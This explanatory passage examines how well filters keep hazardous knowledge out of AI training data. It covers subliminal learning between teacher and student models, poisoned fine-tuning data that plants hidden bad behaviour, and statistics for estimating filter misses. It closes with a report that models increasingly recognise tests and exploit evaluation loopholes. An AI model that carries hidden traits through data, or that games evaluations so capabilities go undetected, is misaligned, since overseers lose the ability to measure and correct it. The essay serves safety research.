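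Let C(D) be a model's capability after training on a data set D. The influence of a group of documents A is then

influence of A = C(D) − C(D without A)

Suppose ten documents give the same hint, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one document changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though the model learned the hint entirely from these ten. A developer who could measure influence perfectly, but only one document at a time, would let all ten through the filter.

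Suppose instead that two documents each contain half of an explanation, and neither half is useful alone. This is the purest form of mosaic, and the filter can prevent the capability by catching either document. Mosaics are hard to stop when they have many spare pieces, as the distances to Paris did.

Influence also varies within a document. Rathi and Radford cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, which estimated how much single tokens influence what a model writes and found substantial variation from one token to the next. A document's overall subject is therefore a rough guide to what a model will learn from it.

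The effect of harmful training examples can also depend on the rest of the training set. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmful examples with little effect on their own could give small models a hidden bad behaviour once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They cite earlier work in which individually innocuous biographical facts had a similar effect.

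### A taste for cats, in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning, the most extreme separation so far between what training data contains and how it influences a model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then ask it to continue short lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A second model, the student, starts as a copy of the same base model and trains on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about the animal, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

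The filter in this design is strict. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that it removed between 23% and 38% of the number data in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The remaining data contained no words, but the preference still got through.

How much gets through depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they adjusted all of a student's parameters, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a very small add-on to the model, it did so 87% of the time.

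In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from a similar contrast that the effect was a fragile by-product of adapters. They also found that it often vanished when the test conditions differed from those in training. One student model named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when the conversation opened with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 13% without it, which is close to the 9% for an untrained model.

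Feng and colleagues then showed that adapters are not necessary. Students whose parameters were all free to change also acquired the preference strongly when trained on 500,000 lists instead of 25,800. They suggest that a flexible model can memorise a small set of lists, whereas a model with less freedom or more examples has to find a simpler way to match them, and the simplest may be to become a little more like the teacher. They conclude that anyone who audits machine-written training data should consider how a developer will use it, because the same data can have almost no effect under one training method and a large effect under another. A hazard score based only on the text would be the same in both cases.

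Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined what in the lists carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the ones before it. In small models called Pythia, these artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. Much of the signal for those models is therefore a slight excess of some numbers across thousands of lists, and no single list has anything wrong with it. Order seems to matter more in another family, OLMo, where only 5% to 36% of the effect survived, and in the larger models of earlier studies, where shuffling the numbers removed most of it.

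### Must the student match the teacher?

Cloud and colleagues found that the number lists worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. They argue that when a student starts from the teacher's parameters and learns to imitate its output, it moves, under suitable conditions, toward the teacher in every respect, including those unrelated to numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that both models need the same internal links between a preference and the numbers it happens to make more likely.

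Tang and colleagues tested the condition by varying one thing at a time among Pythia models of the same size. They compared each student with control students trained on lists from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
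| Order of the training data, but not the starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny when the training data are number lists. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

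The condition matters less when the student learns from more than the teacher's text. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same model. Those probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animal, so a filter that checks only the text misses part of what the student learns from.

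Preferences can also cross between model families in ordinary prose. In an effect called phantom transfer, the teacher's answers to everyday questions pass on a preference even after a language model, told what to look for, has removed the answers it judged to hint at that preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data. The filter missed these traces, so a better one might have caught them, but a better filter would not help with the number lists.

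### Skills as well as tastes

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill, which is closer to a dangerous capability than a favourite animal is, could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed everything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers reached 59.8% accuracy. In a parallel test of a slightly different version, a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

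The student could already count letters a little. To test a skill it lacked completely, Dubiński and colleagues used an arbitrary rule that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this rule. They scored each model by how much of the variation in the correct answers it could predict.

| Model | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92% |
| Student trained on the teacher's token probabilities | 38% |
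| Simple straight-line formula fitted to the examples | 27% |
| Student trained on the teacher's text alone | 0% |

The student that learned from text alone picked up the format of the answers but not the rule. A wholly new skill therefore passed only partly through unrelated material, and only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues call their tasks somewhat artificial and offer them as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in practice. A student from a different model family did not pick up letter counting, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

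Other results also suggest limits. Morgulis and Hewitt report in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that the version with an instructed teacher worked meaningfully in only one of the four models they tried and failed for a more complex attitude such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, where each student became the teacher of the next, seven traits faded or held steady over the generations. In the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

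Subliminal learning matters to a hazard filter mainly when another AI wrote some of the training text. It requires a teacher model that already has the trait, so it gives no reason to think that harmless pages written by people contain hidden weapons knowledge. But a developer might filter the web data for a new model and then add millions of exercises written by an older, unfiltered model of the same family. Screening those exercises for hazardous content might not stop the new model from picking up hazardous abilities from them. None of these experiments transferred a body of technical facts, so the size of that risk is unknown. The developer could avoid it by using a filtered teacher.

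### What the pieces may not supply

A model probably could not rebuild most dangerous capabilities from scraps, because inference can recover only what the remaining text determines. Distances to other cities are enough to identify a city, but many technical facts come from experiments and can't be deduced from anything else. Suppose a procedure depends on five choices with ten options each, and only one combination works. Reasoning cannot identify the right one of the 100,000 combinations if the filter has removed every text that bears on the choices. But partial knowledge can be more useful than it appears. If scattered hints narrow each choice to two options, only 32 combinations remain, and a patient person could try them all.

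Long procedures are also easy to get wrong. If a model works out each step correctly 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all of a 20-step procedure right 36% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to about 1%. A filter could therefore help a lot by removing a few steps that are hard to guess. This calculation overstates the filter's benefit if the user can test steps along the way or already knows some of them.

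Practical skill may be the hardest part to recover, since much of what an experienced worker knows is never written down. But that limits what any model can learn from text, filtered or not, so it is a reason to worry less about models in general rather than a reason to favour filters.

Experiments with filtered models give the reply some direct support. Rathi and Radford's models scored near chance on medical exams even though their training data still contained plenty of biology. O'Brien and colleagues' models did about as badly on hazardous biology when they could not compare the answer options. If models of that size readily inferred a missing subject from related ones, they should have scored higher. But the largest of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that stronger models infer more. The image generator that still made unsafe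 pictures after training on a set with no flagged ones may also have been combining safe parts.

### Small fish that grow

A cod that slips through a trawl's mesh at 25 cm may be 40 cm long in a few years. Similarly, a harmless document that passes a filter may become important once a model has learned from it.

But the cod grows on its own, and when it meets the net again, the net sorts it by its new size. A document doesn't change. It would get the same low score on a second pass, because the danger comes from what the model makes of it together with everything else in the training data. The same documents can become more dangerous if the developer later uses them to train a model that is better at combining them. A document filter can't detect that added danger, so a developer who wants to find it has to examine the finished model.

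## How can anyone measure what got through?

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist whose net brings up no creature shorter than two inches, and who concludes that the sea contains none. An onlooker objects that the net can't hold smaller ones, and the ichthyologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish". The passage, quoted by MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, is about physics. The catch stands for physical knowledge and the net for the senses and intellect that people use to obtain it.

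In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom adapts the parable to a catch of a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches. If the net can't hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence of how common they are, because it would look the same whether or not the pond was full of them. If the net had taken fish at random, the same catch would suggest that small fish were rare.

A developer who reads everything a hazard filter blocked can count the false alarms but not the misses. If the developer also defines "hazardous" as whatever the filter flags, recall is automatically 100%. Fishery scientists face the same difficulty, because a selection curve depends on how many fish entered the net as well as how many stayed.

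### A bag around the bag

The most direct method is to surround the codend with a cover, a second bag of much finer mesh that catches the fish that escape. Adding the fish in the cover to those in the codend gives the number that entered. Wileman and colleagues work through a small set of haddock data from an older handbook.

| Length | In codend | In cover | Share kept | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
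| 23.5 cm | 15 | 60 | 20% | 18% |
| 25.5 cm | 6 | 14 | 30% | 37% |
| 27.5 cm | 14 | 11 | 56% | 60% |
| 29.5 cm | 16 | 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 31.5 cm | 11 | 1 | 92% | 91% |

To fit the curve, they treat each fish as a coin toss that comes up "kept" with probability r(l), and look for the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Here a is −12.60 and b is 0.4725, so

L50 = 12.60 / 0.4725 ≈ 26.7 cm

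selection range = 2.197 / 0.4725 ≈ 4.65 cm

With only 151 fish, L50 could plausibly be anywhere from about 25.8 to 27.5 cm. Without the cover, the scientists would have seen only the 62 fish in the codend. A quarter of those were 23.5 cm long, compared with half of all the haddock that entered.

The cover can change how many fish escape, which is what it is meant to measure. If it lies against the codend, it blocks the meshes and fewer fish escape. Hoops have been proposed since at least 1934 to hold the cover away, but a hooped cover may still slow the water, add drag or frighten fish that see it through the netting.

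The fit also depends on which sizes of fish enter the net. If the cover holds only tiny fish and the codend only very large ones, the data can't show where the curve rises between those sizes. A filter test made up of blatant weapons instructions and plainly harmless text has the same weakness, because even a perfect score doesn't show how the filter handles borderline cases.

Fish far from L50 can also distort the estimated selection range. In three one-hour hauls with a 113 mm codend, the net kept a few percent of even very small haddock, and no logistic curve could match both that and the steep rise in retention at greater lengths. The curve fitted to all 1,721 fish had a selection range of 9.0 cm. When Wileman and colleagues left out fish shorter than 27.5 cm, the range fell to 5.9 cm.

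### Two nets on the same fish

Paired-gear trials don't use a cover. The crew tows the test net and a control net, either side by side or on alternate hauls. The control net's codend mesh is too fine for any fish of interest to escape. The crew can't count the fish that escape from the test net, but comparing the two catches lets them roughly estimate the number.

Dividing one catch by the other would give the wrong answer, because the two nets seldom meet equal numbers of fish. In 1990 Millar and a colleague, Walsh, developed a method that allows for this, called SELECT (for "Share Each Length's Catch Total"). Let p be the share of fish entering either net that enter the test net. Of all the fish of length l that the two nets catch, the share in the test net should be

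φ(l) = p × r(l) / (p × r(l) + 1 − p)

The test net keeps every fish that is long enough, so r(l) is 1 for those fish and φ(l) equals p. The share in the test net therefore rises with length and levels off at p, which lets a computer estimate p along with the curve. Rearranging the formula gives

r(l) = (test catch / control catch) × (1 − p) / p

Another haddock trial, with 1,526 fish, used 87 mm mesh in the test codend and 35 mm mesh in the control. The estimated value of p was 0.57, so the last factor is about 0.75.

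| Length | Control catch | Test catch | Test ÷ control | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 cm | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | 13% |
| 29 cm | 49 | 19 | 0.39 | 29% |
| 30 cm | 60 | 29 | 0.48 | 36% |
| 31 cm | 50 | 51 | 1.02 | 77% |
| 34 cm | 88 | 118 | 1.34 | 101% |

If the scientists had assumed that equal numbers of fish entered each net, they would have concluded that the test net kept 134% of the 34 cm haddock. With p at 0.57, the figure is about 100%, allowing for chance variation. The full fit, which uses every length, gives an L50 of 30.2 cm.

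Selectivity also varies from haul to haul, even when the net is unchanged. In the one-hour hauls with the 113 mm codend, the variance between hauls was 1.78 times what chance alone would produce, so the true margins of error were about a third wider than a simple calculation would give (√1.78 ≈ 1.33). *Introducing selfisher* (Brooks, Melli and colleagues, 2020) describes free software that accounts for this variation by resampling. The software draws hauls at random from the real ones, draws fish at random within each haul, and fits the curve again. It typically repeats these steps a thousand times or more, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error.

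If both nets let some fish out, the trial can show only how they compare. Wileman and colleagues give the example of a new codend that halves the catch of 20 cm fish. The new codend may have cut retention from 40% to 20%, or from 10% to 5%. Similarly, a developer who learns that one filter blocks twice as much as another still doesn't know how much either misses.

### Reading a sample of what passed

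A developer can imitate the covered codend by having a stronger judge, such as an expert or a larger AI model, rescreen what the filter passed. With training data, this has an advantage over the trials at sea because the passed documents are still on disk, and examining them can't affect how the filter sorted them.

A fish can be measured with a ruler, but deciding whether a document is hazardous requires a judge, which can be wrong. In Friedrich and colleagues' image study, four judges gave figures that differed by a factor of two. If a judge recognises only 80% of the hazardous documents it reads, the estimate of how many the filter missed will be a fifth too low. A larger sample won't reveal hazardous documents that both the filter and the judge miss.

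The sample also has to be large, because misses are rare in any filter worth having. If a share q of the passed documents are hazardous, a random sample of n contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fraction q of the documents that passed the filter are hazardous, a random sample needs about 3/q documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one hazardous document. Estimating the number of misses requires a much larger sample. The margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is about 1.96/√k, where k is the number of hazardous documents found, so a 20% margin requires finding about 96 of them.

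| Hazardous share of what passed | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for an estimate within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 96 million |

Even a sample with no misses can be weak evidence. Suppose a filter screens 100 million documents and removes 1 million, of which 100,000 are hazardous. The developer checks 30,000 of the 99 million that passed and finds no hazardous ones. The hazardous share of the passed documents could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean 9,900 misses and a recall of only 91%. To be equally confident that recall is at least 99%, the developer would need to check nearly 300,000 documents and again find no hazardous ones.

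An AI judge can read millions of documents, but people then have to check what it flags. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. In a sample of 30,000 documents, three of them hazardous, it would raise about 30 false alarms, which an expert can sort through in a day or so. In a sample of 3 million, also with three hazardous documents, it would raise about 3,000.

Developers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. Suppose 1 million of the passed documents scored just below the threshold and 1% of those are hazardous, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the other 98 million. Checking 1,000 borderline documents would turn up about ten misses, while finding ten among the rest would take checking about 100,000. But the borderline group has 10,000 misses and the rest has 9,800, so a developer who checked only the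 borderline group would overlook nearly half of all misses.

Using two judges gives a rough estimate of how many misses both overlook. Suppose one finds 80 misses in a sample and the other finds 60, with 48 documents found by both. The second judge found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the misses, there are 100 in total. The judges found 92 between them, so about eight remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes the judges make independent mistakes. If they tend to overlook the same documents, more than eight remain.

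### Planting known items

Because hazardous items are rare, a developer can plant known ones and count how many the filter blocks. If 300 items are planted and the filter blocks them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of such items. The developer can trace the whole selection curve by planting items at several levels of hazard. In live traffic, sending test requests by every route would also reveal any route that bypasses the filter, like the one the contractors' traffic took at Anthropic.

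Planted items can't show how many hazardous items the real stream contains. Their main weakness, though, is that they may differ from the real ones. Suppose a filter catches 98% of hazardous scientific papers but only 60% of hazardous forum posts. If nine tenths of the planted items are papers, measured recall is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 94%

If four fifths of the hazardous items in the real stream are forum posts, true recall is

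0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 60% ≈ 68%

Planting more items of the same kind would make the 94% more precise without bringing it closer to 68%. Bostrom gives an example of this kind of failure. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* predicted a large victory for Alf Landon in the US presidential election, which Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, so it missed many poor voters, who favoured Roosevelt. George Gallup predicted the result correctly with a sample a thousandth of the size.

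Items written by a language model are particularly likely to differ from real ones. Anthropic found that its best classifier on documents written by Claude made a worse filter on web pages. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for classifiers trained almost entirely on scientific papers, so they added rewritten papers and web pages. They also kept all versions of a paper in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognising a rewrite of a paper it had already seen.

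### Training a pair of models

As with paired nets, researchers can train one model with the filter and one without. Comparing them shows how much capability survives but not how it got through, because hazardous documents the filter missed and documents below its threshold both raise the filtered model's score. A third model, trained after a stronger judge removes most of the remaining hazardous documents, can help separate these causes. If it scores no lower than the first filtered model, misses probably weren't the main cause. Friedrich and colleagues did something similar with their four-judge image filter.

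The two models have to be alike in everything except the filter. Filtering leaves less text, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some documents more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. They also considered whether the filter had made the model worse at all multiple-choice questions by removing exam-style text. When they gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points on the hazardous-biology questions. The gap stayed at nearly ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

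Results vary between training runs, as catches vary between hauls. In the image study, five runs on the same data differed by almost five points. Repeating a language model's training is expensive. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors, and the computing contract for all of their pretraining was $476,000. Because runs vary, a comparison of one filtered model with one unfiltered model has a wider margin of error than one calculated from the number of test questions alone.

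### Whose text the filter removes

Outsiders can audit a filter only if the developer releases the data both before and after filtering, or enough detail to repeat the process. Outsiders can get both filtered and unfiltered versions of C4, a set of web text that Google researchers designed and screened with a list of offensive words. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues linked this filtering to a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination.

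Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that such openness had become rare. They then tested seven filters on five samples of English web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 pages. They picked out people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. For each group, the table gives the share of text mentioning it that each filter removed.

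| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
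| Similarity to popular web links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true only of the first five filters, which look for offensive language. The last two, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, removed more text about men. They also removed far more text overall, so a developer who worried only about the offensive-language filters would overlook the larger losses.

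These figures count everything a filter removed, whether or not it should have. The Shutterstock list removed about 30 times as much text about Western women as the Perspective classifier did. The list may have flagged a lot of harmless text, Perspective may have missed a lot of abuse, or both. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the sentences on which the two disagree. The study covered only English, so it can't show which targets of abuse go unnoticed in other languages. It also counted only people well known enough to have an entry in the database.

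None of the seven filters was designed to catch weapons knowledge, but the same kind of audit would work for one that was. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used includes "human papilloma virus-associated squamous cell carcinoma" and "microcephaly", so filtering with it may well remove pages that patients and doctors need. Counting the removed pages by subject would show how many such pages are lost.

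### A test that rewards guessing

Comparing a pair of models is only as informative as the test used, and the usual test for hazardous biology, WMDP-Bio, is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%. Their two main filtered models scored lower, at 40% and 41% on the full set of 1,273 questions.

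They then gave three larger models the answer choices without the questions. The models chose correctly 55%, 51% and 50% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. All three were right on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. O'Brien and colleagues left these questions out of their 868-question test.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
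| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The 868 remaining questions are better but may still be partly guessable. The first of the three larger models got 696 questions right without seeing them. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 34%, and the same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two models. These figures probably slightly understate how guessable the set is, because O'Brien and colleagues chose it by removing questions that these same models had guessed.

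This matters for estimates of how much knowledge survives a filter. With 25% as the score for a model that knows nothing, the strong filter left 53% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the 868 questions. With 30%, the share falls to

(34.7 − 30) / (43.2 − 30) ≈ 36%

Nobody has measured the right baseline for a model of this size, which may be worse at guessing than the larger ones.

The other corrected set, with 1,076 questions, is for the cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. They also adjusted each answer's probability for its length, because a longer text almost always has a lower total probability.

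Even models not filtered for this purpose score much lower on the cloze test. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 72% on the full multiple-choice test and 46% on the cloze test. The format can also change how two models compare. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored nine points higher than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model on the 868 questions, but the two scored almost the same on the cloze test. The cloze test may err in the other direction and underestimate a model's knowledge, since a model that has learned a fact may give the listed answer a low probability and a different wording a higher one.

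One failed experiment shows how easily these tests can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite papers on hazardous biology to be full of errors, then added the false versions to the training data of the model they were testing, hoping to make it more ignorant. Its scores for hazardous knowledge often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model more familiar with the language of biology, which helped it guess.

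Even a test whose answers nobody could guess would cover only part of the danger. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, but making a weapon may also require a model to interpret images or use tools over many steps. More capable models create another problem, similar to the effect of a cover on a trawl. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.
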